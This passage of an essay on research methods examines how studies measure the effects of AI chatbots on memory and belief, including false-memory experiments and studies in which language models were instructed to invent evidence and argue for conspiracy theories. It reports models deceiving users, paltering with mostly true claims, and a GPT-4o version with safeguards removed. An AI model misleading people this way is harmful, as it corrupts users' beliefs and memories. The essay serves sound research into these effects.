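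(40 − 25) − (18 − 13) = 10 points

Non-readers found the claim about sleep more believable than the claim about seaweed. Subtracting the readers' foil rate from their target rate, which would give 22 points, would therefore be wrong.

The accuracy of this correction depends on the foil. If the foil is implausible, the correction misses most of the yes-saying. If the foil is too close to the AI's answer, the correction removes part of the real effect. Using several foils is safer than using one, but each makes the test longer and exposes people to another false claim, which the researchers must correct in the debriefing.

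The subtractions also add uncertainty. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the final 10 points is about 11.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. Bringing the margin down to 6 points takes about 800 people in each group. In the robbery experiment, everyone answered the same memory questions, but Chan and colleagues report false memories only for the five suggested details. A rate for false details that no question had suggested would have shown whether the chatbot also made people more willing to say yes in general.

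The task given to the unexposed comparison group also matters. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), this group chatted with the same AI about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so any conversation with a chatbot might have changed people's views on those topics. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, the comparison group recorded their own views, which separated the effect of talking to the AI from the effect of thinking about the subject. An unrelated task of the same length also makes it harder for participants to guess which group they are in, but they must be paid for as much time as the real task takes.

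### Random order

A probe can influence answers to later probes. If readers first rate "In the trial, people on dummy pills improved just as much", they learn the fact the chatbot left out, and may then give a lower rating to the claim that Brellin works. Randomizing the order for each person prevents one fixed order from distorting everyone's answers in the same way.

Randomizing the order of the probes spreads this influence across them but doesn't remove it. An answer is unaffected by other probes only if the reader saw that probe first. With six probes and 600 readers, that is about 100 readers for each probe. Researchers can compare these answers with later ones to see whether order matters, but they need a large sample to detect any influence that isn't strong. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* used a simpler version. Half of the participants took a memory test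 after answering two questions about how much they trusted their memory, and the other half took the test first.

### The Solomon four-group design

A comparison group can't reveal pretest sensitisation if everyone takes the pretest. In *The AI's Poker Face*, for example, all 616 participants rated the main statement before and after the task. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any effect the first rating has on everyone, but it doesn't show whether that rating changed how people responded to the AI.

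The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, solves this by giving the pretest to only half the sample. Within each half, some people read the AI's answer and others do not. Suppose these are the mean credences in Brellin at the end:

| | Read the answer | Did not read it | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Brellin beforehand | 52 | 43 | 9 |
| Did not rate it beforehand | 55 | 40 | 15 |

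The pretest raised the final credence from 40 to 43 among people who read nothing, perhaps because the claim had become familiar. It lowered the credence from 55 to 52 among readers, perhaps because they read more critically. Reading the answer therefore raised credence by 15 points without the pretest and by 9 points with it, so the pretest sensitisation was 9 − 15 = −6 points. A study that pretested everyone would have reported only the 9-point effect and understated how much the answer moves ordinary readers, who take no pretest.

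The design needs many participants because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. If individual credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple two-group experiment needs fewer than 100 people in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15-point effect. For the same chance of detecting the 6 points of sensitisation, the design needs about 2,200 people.

Researchers who care only about the average effect can skip the pretest and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable, but their estimates will be less precise. If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first rating roughly halves the number of participants needed. Without a first rating, researchers also can't see which readers changed their minds.

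## False details added to a chat about a news article

Even a neutrally worded question can measure something other than belief. People who discuss a news article with a chatbot may later say, wrongly, that the article contained a detail the chatbot made up, but they may not think the detail is true. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, used a misleading chatbot to produce such mistakes. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that language models may "introduce false beliefs in their users", although the recall questions covered only what the article had said.

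### Three articles and fifteen questions

Each of the 180 participants read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After the participants did a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 36. One group had no contact with an AI. Two groups read GPT-4o's summary of the article, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got a version that mixed false details with true points.

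Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten were about key points of the article and five were about false details. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence in each answer.

People who talked with the misleading chatbot accepted the most false details and recognised the fewest true points of all five groups. They were less confident about the true points than people in the honest groups, and their overall confidence was the lowest of any group that used an AI. People who read the misleading summary accepted slightly more false details and recognised slightly fewer true points than the honest groups and the group without AI, but Hedrih reports that these differences could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, which may be true of the averages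 even if the differences are not statistically clear.

With 36 people in each group, a difference must be about two-thirds of a standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers could therefore have missed a moderate effect of the misleading summary. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the study, says that the misleading chatbot produced 2.92 times as many false memories as reading the article alone. The post wrongly says that every participant read all three articles, so this figure may be wrong too. The ratio also doesn't show how many false details people accepted. It could mean a rise from 0.5 to about 1.5 out of five, or from 1 to about 3.

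A general tendency to say yes can't easily explain the results. The right answer about a key point was "yes", so people who had become more willing to agree with anything would have recognised more true points. These people recognised fewer. They had become worse at distinguishing what was in the article from what wasn't.

It is less clear why they lost true points. The false details may have interfered with their memory of the article. But readers who noticed that the chatbot and the article didn't match might also have become more cautious and chosen "unsure" more often. In that case, the drop in confidence would be a sign that some readers had partly detected the false details. Pataranutaporn and colleagues have published the survey data and analysis code, so other researchers can check how often people chose "unsure" and whether all three articles show the same pattern, although each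 group had only 12 readers per article.

### What a wrong "yes" can mean

According to the blog post, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article with a reader when it mentioned rumours that the government's security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance. It then asked what the reader thought about the balance between security and privacy. Suppose the reader later says that the article described the grants as a cover for surveillance.

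One possible reason is source confusion, which means remembering a claim but misremembering where it came from. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for working out a memory's origin. *Face/Off*, a study of films altered with deepfakes, describes remembering as an inference about where a mental experience came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) list some of the clues people use, such as what they saw, when and where it happened, how they felt and how much mental effort it took. When these clues are too similar for two sources, people rely on how familiar the claim seems or how easily it comes to mind. If someone discusses an article with a chatbot minutes after reading it, few clues distinguish the two sources, because both are text on a screen about the same subject.

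A reader can also remember that the chatbot mentioned surveillance and still say yes. The chatbot was supposed to be discussing the article, so someone who doesn't remember the passage about grants might reasonably assume the chatbot was reporting it. This person trusts the chatbot's account of the article but doesn't falsely remember reading the claim.

The reader may also be guessing. Some claims seem familiar even to people who have never come across them. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news* showed roughly 3,700 people true and invented news stories, and 22.6 per cent reported a clear or vague memory of at least one invented story. About a quarter of those asked about an invented story on a contact-tracing app said they remembered it, compared with about 6 per cent for one on chilli peppers. Participants who remembered both true and invented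 stories gave vaguer sources for the invented ones, so asking where someone read a claim can help to identify guesses.

The five groups in *Slip Through the Chat* allow some correction for guessing, because the people without AI answered the same questions about the false details, but they don't separate source confusion from trust in the chatbot. Another experiment from the same laboratory comes closer to separating the two. MIT Media Lab reports that 200 people looked at images and then saw either the same images again or versions altered by AI. The group that saw AI-generated videos of edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections of the originals as the group that saw unedited images. Flam, in *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, adds that the researchers told participants beforehand that they would see AI-created content. If people knew this and still misremembered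 the originals, trust in the AI's accuracy is a less likely explanation.

Misremembering what the article said is different from holding a false belief about the world. A reader can correctly remember an article's claim and think the journalist got it wrong. And if the chatbot had added a true fact about shoplifting that the article left out, a reader who attributed it to the article would have a false memory but a true belief.

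False recall could still lead to false belief, because a claim seems more credible when people think it came from a newspaper. Pataranutaporn told Flam that someone who can convince people they once read a claim on a newspaper's website doesn't need to fake the website to deceive them. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said. Whether the readers in his experiment came to believe the false details depends on how much they trusted the article and whether the details seemed plausible to them.

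People's judgements can also differ when their recall does not, so a memory test alone can miss a difference. In the small study of witness statements by Zhou and colleagues, people who used the ordinary version of GPT-4 had almost the same memory scores as people who used a version that asked open questions, but they judged the intruder in the video significantly more harshly.

### Changed memories or filled gaps

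Misinformation might damage a memory, or it might only give an answer to people who never remembered the detail. In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test could not show which had happened. In their experiments, people saw slides of a theft that included a tool, such as a hammer. Some then read an account in which the tool was a screwdriver, while others read an account that mentioned only a tool. In the standard test, people choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, which nobody had mentioned.

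Suppose that 40 of 100 people remember the hammer and the other 60 guess. Without misinformation, 70 will be right on either test. Now suppose the account replaces the hammer with a screwdriver, and 40 of the 60 who would have guessed choose the screwdriver. Only 50 people will be right on the standard test, although nobody has lost a memory. On the modified test the screwdriver isn't an option, so those 40 guess and 70 people are right again. If the account had instead made 20 people forget the hammer, only 60 would be right on the modified test.

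Across six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found these average shares of correct answers:

| | Standard test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 72% | 75% |
| Misled | 37% | 72% |

The large effect on the standard test nearly vanished on the modified one, and they concluded that misinformation does not impair the original memory.

The 37 per cent result also suggests that some people deferred to the misleading account. Of the people who were not misled, 72 per cent chose correctly, which implies that about 44 per cent remembered the hammer and half of the remaining 56 per cent guessed right. Even if everyone who didn't remember the hammer had chosen the screwdriver after reading the misleading account, 44 per cent would still have been right, rather than 37. So if the memories were intact, some people must have remembered the hammer and chosen the screwdriver anyway, presumably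 because they trusted the researchers' text more than their own memories. Readers of an article might defer to a chatbot in the same way.

Critics objected that the modified test leaves out the suggested detail, so it can't show whether that detail interferes with remembering the original. Robert Belli, in *Influences of Misleading Postevent Information* (1989), and Barbara Tversky and Michael Tuchin, in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony* (1989), asked about each object separately with yes-or-no questions. Misled people accepted the original object less often than people who hadn't been misled. Zaragoza and McCloskey replied that this result doesn't require any damage to memory, because someone who has accepted that the tool was a screwdriver will say no to the hammer.

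In *Misinformation and Memory* (1989), Elizabeth Loftus and Hunter Hoffman argued instead that when people sincerely come to remember a screwdriver, this new memory matters regardless of what has happened to the old one.

In *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details* (1990), Stephen Lindsay removed deference by telling people before the test that none of the right answers had appeared in the account. They therefore had good reason to leave out anything they remembered reading there. People did this successfully when the account had been easy to distinguish from the slides, but they still reported suggested details when the two were hard to tell apart, which is strong evidence of source confusion. Researchers could use the same instruction with a chatbot, telling people that none of the details it added were in the article and then checking which ones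 they still attributed to the article.

Later evidence suggests that there is some damage, but so little that McCloskey and Zaragoza were nearly right to say there was none. In a 1994 review of 44 experiments with the modified test, David Payne, Michael Toglia and Jeffrey Anastasi found that misled people scored about four percentage points lower on average.

The dispute matters less when a chatbot adds a detail than when it changes one. If the shoplifting article didn't mention the motive for the grants, readers had no memory of it for the chatbot to damage. To test for damage, researchers would need the chatbot to contradict the article. For example, the article could put the grants at £7 million and the chatbot could say £12 million. In a modified test, people would then choose between £7 million and £9 million. The same approach has no "unsure" option, so it could also help show whether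 the readers who recognised fewer true points had lost those memories or had merely become cautious.

### Who had the idea?

Source confusion also affects people who use an honest AI. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each solution. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and when they did, they had to paste its text rather than type their own.

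About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they had to say whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and likewise for the sentence. The researchers' statistical model gives these rates of correct answers about the idea:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
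| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

People with no memory of the source would get about 50 per cent by guessing, so 37.7 per cent is worse than chance. People who had written a sentence themselves usually claimed the AI's idea as their own too.

Some participants may have used a rule of thumb, such as "I wrote this, so it was my idea." This rule gives the right answer only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, so the 79.3 per cent for work done entirely with AI may reflect the rule as much as memory. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

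Participants claimed to remember 39 per cent of the new sentences about problems they had worked on, compared with 18 per cent of those about unfamiliar problems, even though the researchers had made the new sentences on familiar problems distinctive. One, for example, proposed cleaning the sea with genetically modified "AquaClean" kelp. A test about a news article therefore needs new sentences on the article's subject, because sentences about something else would make false recognition look rarer than it is.

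The participants had produced or copied these ideas themselves, and the ideas were proposals, which can't be true or false, so the experiment can't show what happens to false claims that people only read. But it suggests a risk for claims that readers initially reject. If someone doubts the story about surveillance only because it came from a chatbot, they lose their reason to doubt it once they forget where it came from.

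### Three questions instead of one

Researchers can find out what a wrong "yes" means by asking three separate questions about each false detail: did the chatbot say it, did the article say it, and is it true? The table shows what each pattern of answers suggests when the correct answers are yes, no and no. In the third column, "yes" means a credence above 50. The last column is a hypothetical example of how 100 people might answer after chatting with the misleading chatbot about the grants.

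| Chatbot said it | Article said it | It is true | Likely meaning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Missed, forgot or ignored the claim | 20 |
| No | No | Yes | Believes it, from before or from a forgotten source | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | Confuses the source but doubts the claim | 10 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Confuses the source and believes the claim | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | Remembers the chatbot's claim and rejects it | 30 |
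| Yes | No | Yes | Knows the claim is the chatbot's and believes it | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Thinks the chatbot repeated the article, but doubts both | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Thinks the chatbot repeated the article, and believes both | 10 |

Any single row can also contain guesses, which is why people who had an honest chat should answer the same questions.

In this example, 35 people say the article contained the claim, but 20 of them don't believe it. Another 15 believe the claim and correctly say it was not in the article. A test like the one in *Slip Through the Chat* would count these 15 as unharmed despite their false belief. Suppose that after an honest chat, 10 people in 100 attribute the claim to the article and 20 believe it. The misleading chatbot would then have raised false recall by 25 points and false belief by only 10.

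The largest group in the table is the 30 people who remember the chatbot's false claim but reject it. Researchers who asked only what the chatbot had said would find that 60 per cent of people recalled the claim, twice the share who believe it. If they treated recall as a sign of deception, they would wrongly count those 30 people as deceived. Paquin and colleagues found a similar gap between recall and belief in their weight-loss experiment.

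This error can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a warning beside the chat makes people examine each claim more carefully. They may then remember more of the false claims but believe fewer of them. Researchers relying on a recall test would wrongly conclude that the warning had made people easier to deceive.

The questions about truth should come before the questions about source, because asking whether a claim came from the article or the chatbot reminds people that the two may differ and could make them doubt claims they had accepted. The source questions can then offer four answers: the article, the chatbot, both or neither. This format can itself reduce mistakes. In Lindsay and Marcia Johnson's *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989), people who answered only "yes" or "no" attributed suggested details to the scene they had witnessed, while people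 who had to name the source of each item did not. A source question therefore shows what people can work out when prompted, which may be more than they would work out when repeating a claim to a friend.

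## Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories, and the correction afterwards

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 people in the United States discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers asked people directly whether the theory was true, and asked again after a correction. Most of the chatbots could move belief substantially in either direction, and one told to use only accurate claims still raised belief. A corrective conversation then brought belief below its starting level, but people gave that rating straight after the correction.

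### The same theory, argued both ways

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. After the conversation, participants rated the same sentence again.

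One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The chatbot agreed and supplied invented evidence, and after a few messages the participant was 99 per cent sure.

The design avoids two weaknesses of the headline experiment. People supplied their own theories, so the results don't depend on a set of 28 headlines. Their initial ratings were also near the middle of the scale, so they could rise or fall.

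Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Its 1,092 participants began with an average belief of 55. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects differed by 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so the study found no sign that arguing against the theory was more persuasive than arguing for it. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people, and belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to argue for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

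None of the studies had a comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues rely instead on earlier experiments that did, such as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), and say that unrelated conversations leave belief essentially unchanged. But participants in those experiments had named a theory they believed, and the ratings of people who are unsure might drift more. If everyone's rating in Study 1 had drifted upwards by one point, the true effects would be 12.6 points for the theory and 13.1 against it, so arguing against the theory would have had the larger effect. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups would stay the same, because the drift would affect both equally.

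Large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In Study 1, 16 per cent of people in that group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of people whose chatbot argued for the theory. The researchers suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. Part of the difference may come from unequal room to move on the scale, as in the headline experiment. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise 40 points, and only people who started at 40 or above could fall 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for the fall. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60 would show whether this explains part of the difference.

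People rated the chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory more highly than the one that argued against it. In Study 1, its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the other chatbot's, and people said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among the people who were misled and by 0.37 among the others. One sentence in the paper says that people preferred the chatbots that argued against the theories across all four studies. This contradicts the abstract and the results of the first two studies, and is probably a mistake.

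People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Danry and colleagues had found a similar pattern for trust, but they measured trust after the task. Costello and colleagues measured it beforehand, so the persuasion can't have caused it. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Four newer models

Study 4 assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The instructions allowed every model to invent evidence, and the researchers left each company's safeguards in place. The table shows what happened when they told the models to argue for the theory.

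| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When the researchers told the chatbots to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini's figures combine results from two versions, because Google upgraded the model during the study.

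GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 per cent. The fall of 14 points therefore shows what happens when someone asks this model to promote a conspiracy theory, but not how persuasive the model would be if it agreed. Both matter, so researchers testing beliefs should report results for all conversations and, separately, for those in which the model did as they asked.

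Among the other three models, Claude raised belief the most, although the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to rely on a count of false claims to predict how much a text will mislead people.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

Participants in Study 4 also wrote one imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and one after, and said how likely they would be to share each. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything. Five language models scored how far each post supported the theory. On a sample of 150 posts chosen to be difficult, the models' classification of posts as for or against the theory matched a researcher's 87 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.62.

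After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory raised the proportion who would probably share a supporting post by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 with Gemini. With GPT-5.2, that proportion fell by 20.8 points.

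In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posting about three times as much as arguing for it. Across all conversations, the paper reports a ratio of 28 to 1. That ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5.2 brought the average effect of arguing for a theory close to zero, so it is a poor measure of persuasion.

Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. They argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain the gap, since belief moved in both directions. A wish to look responsible could still explain part of the gap, because someone may be willing to move a slider towards a conspiracy theory but reluctant to tell researchers they would spread it. However, Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people's stated intentions predict what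 they share.

Neither belief nor posting can replace the other as a measure. Changes in the two correlated at only about 0.4 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.3 when it argued against. The advantage of arguing against a theory was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued. Testing only belief would have underestimated how much debunking reduces the spread of a theory, and testing only posting would have missed most of the harm from promoting one.

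### Misleading people with mostly true claims

For Study 3, the researchers again used the ordinary GPT-4o and recruited 818 people to talk with it. This time they withdrew the chatbot's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments.

| | False claims, arguing for | Change in belief | False claims, arguing against | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
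| Study 1: safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| Study 2: ordinary model | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Study 3: accurate claims only | 5.9% | +4.55 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, which is consistent with Costello and Pennycook's finding in *Just the Facts* (2026) that debunking relies on facts. Arguing for the theories had less than half its earlier effect, but still raised belief by 4.55 points (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 6.6).

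The comparison between studies is weaker than the comparisons within them because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to studies. Participants in Study 3 were 48 years old on average, about 11 years younger than those in Study 2. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and arguing against the theories had similar effects in both studies, which suggests that the two samples were about equally open to persuasion. The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described all three experiments as preregistered. The July revision says that Study 3 had no registration of its own and labels all its results exploratory.

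The average of 4.55 points combines two kinds of conversation. In 14.8 per cent of them, the chatbot did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, which is 64 per cent of the effect in Study 2. The average therefore understates how effective a mostly truthful argument for a conspiracy theory was.

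Costello and colleagues attribute the instruction's success largely to the conversations in which the chatbot changed sides. Yet even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, the rise fell by about 4.2 points, from 11.9 to about 7.7. The conversations in which it didn't account for the other 3 or so. Having to stick to accurate claims seems to have reduced the effect at least as much by weakening the chatbot's case as by making the chatbot abandon it. This split is rough, because the chatbot may have given up on the theories with the least evidence and kept arguing for those that were easier to defend.

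To check the chatbots' accuracy, the researchers had a language model break each reply into separate factual claims and discard those too vague to check. Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, then rated each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false. They checked 95,707 claims from the first three studies. The same method classified 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

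Costello and colleagues explain the remaining effect as paltering. A chatbot that can't make up evidence can still stress suggestive facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side so that they imply something false. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. As evidence, they report that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

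Paltering is the most likely explanation, but another is possible because 5.9 per cent of the claims were false. A conversation contained about 12 checkable claims. If the false ones were spread at random, about half of the conversations in Study 3 would have contained at least one, and a single striking falsehood might have accounted for much of the persuasion. The results from the most accurate quarter of conversations don't rule this out, because researchers picked those conversations by their average score, which can be high even if one claim is false. The theories in that quarter may also have had more real evidence behind them. A stricter analysis would use only conversations with no false claims.

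The rating of the theory can't resolve this either, because it covers only the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot argues that the first Moon landing was faked. It says, correctly, that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the television signal, and it leaves out that good copies of the broadcast survive. A test with three probes might give these mean credences:

| Probe | Truth | Before | After |
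|---|---|---|---|
| NASA probably erased its original recordings. | True | 35 | 80 |
| Good copies of the broadcast survive. | True | 70 | 55 |
| The landing was faked. | False | 40 | 48 |

Researchers need to ask about both the conclusion and the separate claims that support it. The false belief is in the conclusion, so asking only about the erased recordings would show just that the chatbot had taught people something, which in a sense it had. Asking about each claim, including any false ones in the transcript, helps to show which ones people accepted and why belief in the conclusion rose by 8 points. If that belief rises even among people who accepted nothing false, paltering is a much more convincing explanation.

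### The corrective conversation

In the first three studies, the researchers debriefed everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory. These participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm they understood that they had probably been exposed to false claims. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation including the first chatbot's instructions, then rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Afterwards, participants rated the theory a third time. The participant whose rating of the chemtrails theory had reached 99 learned that the trails are ordinary condensation and lowered the rating to 10.

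| Change in belief since the start | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for the theory, before correction | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| The same people, after correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Chatbot argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1 and by 15.4 in Study 2. Costello and colleagues conclude that it more than undid the persuasion, which is true relative to people's starting level of belief. The last row of the table allows a stricter comparison, with people who heard only the case against a theory. In Study 2, they ended about 13 points below their starting level, whereas people who first heard the case for it ended only about 3 points below. The same version of GPT-4o conducted both kinds of conversation. Some of the gap of nearly 10 points may be an effect of the first conversation that the correction did not remove.

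It may also have other causes. The correcting chatbot was meant to rebut particular claims, while the one arguing against the theory could choose its best arguments. To test this, researchers would need a group that received a similar correction without hearing the false case first.

This kind of correction is also poorly suited to paltering, because a chatbot that looks for false claims has little to rebut when nearly every claim was true. In the Moon example, the correcting chatbot would have to confirm that NASA probably erased the recordings and then explain what the first chatbot had left out.

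### Beliefs that survive their evidence

Psychologists have two main reasons to doubt that telling people the truth restores their earlier beliefs. One is belief perseverance, the survival of a belief after its basis has gone. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates false feedback on an unfamiliar task, so that some thought they had done well and others badly. The researchers then told them that the results had been assigned at random before the task. The students' impressions of their own ability persisted. Observers who had watched both the task and the debriefing also kept their impressions of the students' ability.

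A belief can survive a correction because people find their own reasons for it. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, participants read an invented study and two invented cases suggesting that firefighters who take risks do their job better. A reader may work out why daring would help in a fire, and that reasoning still seems sound after the reader learns that the cases were invented. A conversation gives people even more opportunity to come up with reasons, because they have to answer. The participant who worried about chemtrails went from tentative concern to saying that people needed to stand up to those in power. A rebuttal of the chatbot's false claims doesn't necessarily address what the participant added.

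When Ross and colleagues also explained how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited, the students' false beliefs about themselves mostly disappeared. After a chatbot has argued for a conspiracy theory, a similar debriefing would involve telling people that the claim was false, warning them that they might still feel the theory had some truth to it, and explaining why.

The other reason is the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information they know to be wrong. In a typical experiment, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws this. Many people still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even among people who demonstrably remember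 the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* reports that a correction usually reduces reliance on the false information, but often not to the level of people who never read it.

A likely cause is that a correction can leave people without an explanation. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains that people who learn that their explanation of an event is wrong, but aren't given another, may fall back on the original. People may also remember the false claim but not the correction. The chemtrail correction did at least offer another explanation, that condensation causes the trails.

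These experiments suggest ending a belief test by asking people to explain something related to the theory, such as why some aircraft trails last longer than others. Someone can give "the government spreads chemtrails" a low rating of 10 and still answer that aircraft are releasing something. Costello and colleagues asked people only to rate the theory, so they could not have detected this.

### Repair or compliance

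A rating taken seconds after a correction may show what people think, or what they have just learned is the right answer. The participants had confirmed in writing that the AI had probably misled them, and a second chatbot had then told them why, so returning to a high rating would have meant contradicting both the chatbot and themselves. The demand effects discussed above are probably strongest at this point, because it was obvious which answer the researchers wanted. The chemtrail participant's ratings of 49, 99 and 10 within one session could mean that the participant changed their mind twice, or that they agreed each time with the chatbot they had just talked to.

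Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that ordinary debriefings often fail to undo the effects of false claims. They repeated an earlier experiment in which false claims about Covid-19 vaccines made people more reluctant to be vaccinated. People asked straight after the false claims were 14.3 percentage points more hesitant than a comparison group. People debriefed before being asked were still 8.4 points more hesitant, and the 5.9-point improvement could have been due to chance. Debriefing worked better for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

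The researchers then tried a detailed correction followed by a button marked "I affirm". To continue, people had to acknowledge that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. This improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. But the text beside the button also stated the correct answer, so people had affirmed it just before the researchers measured their belief. Clayton and colleagues say they don't know how sincere or lasting the change was.

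A study of fake news rather than chatbots found more reassuring results one week after a correction. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people who had read invented Covid-19 stories, including the one about the contact-tracing app. Immediately after the first session, the researchers told each person which two stories were false and gave the facts. A week later, people rated those stories slightly less truthful (18.9 out of 100) than invented stories they were seeing for the first time (22.1).

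The debriefing had not worked for everyone. Even after a second correction, 21.6 per cent said they believed the story about the app. Fewer than half of the original participants took part in the follow-up, so those who came back may have been the people who took the debriefing most seriously.

Researchers can make compliance less likely without waiting a week. They could ask for the final rating in what looks like a separate survey, or ask questions that the correction did not answer. In Study 4, people wrote posts about the theory in their own words, but they wrote the last one before the debriefing. Another post afterwards would have shown whether they could explain what was wrong with the theory or had only learned which end of the slider to choose.

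### One line or a full correction

The headline experiment ended with a very short debriefing. Danry and colleagues told participants that all the feedback came from an AI and added, "Some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive", but did not say which. Participants who then distrusted everything the AI had said would lose what they had learned from the honest half of the feedback, and any who decided that the Abort-a-Palooza story was true would leave still believing that false story. The researchers took no ratings after the debriefing, so nobody knows which was more common.

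In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew. During small talk about food and hobbies, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. People later received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone exactly which statements had been wrong and corrected them again, stating the truth before and after each false claim (a "truth sandwich"). They also gave participants reading material on health and nutrition and let them ask questions.

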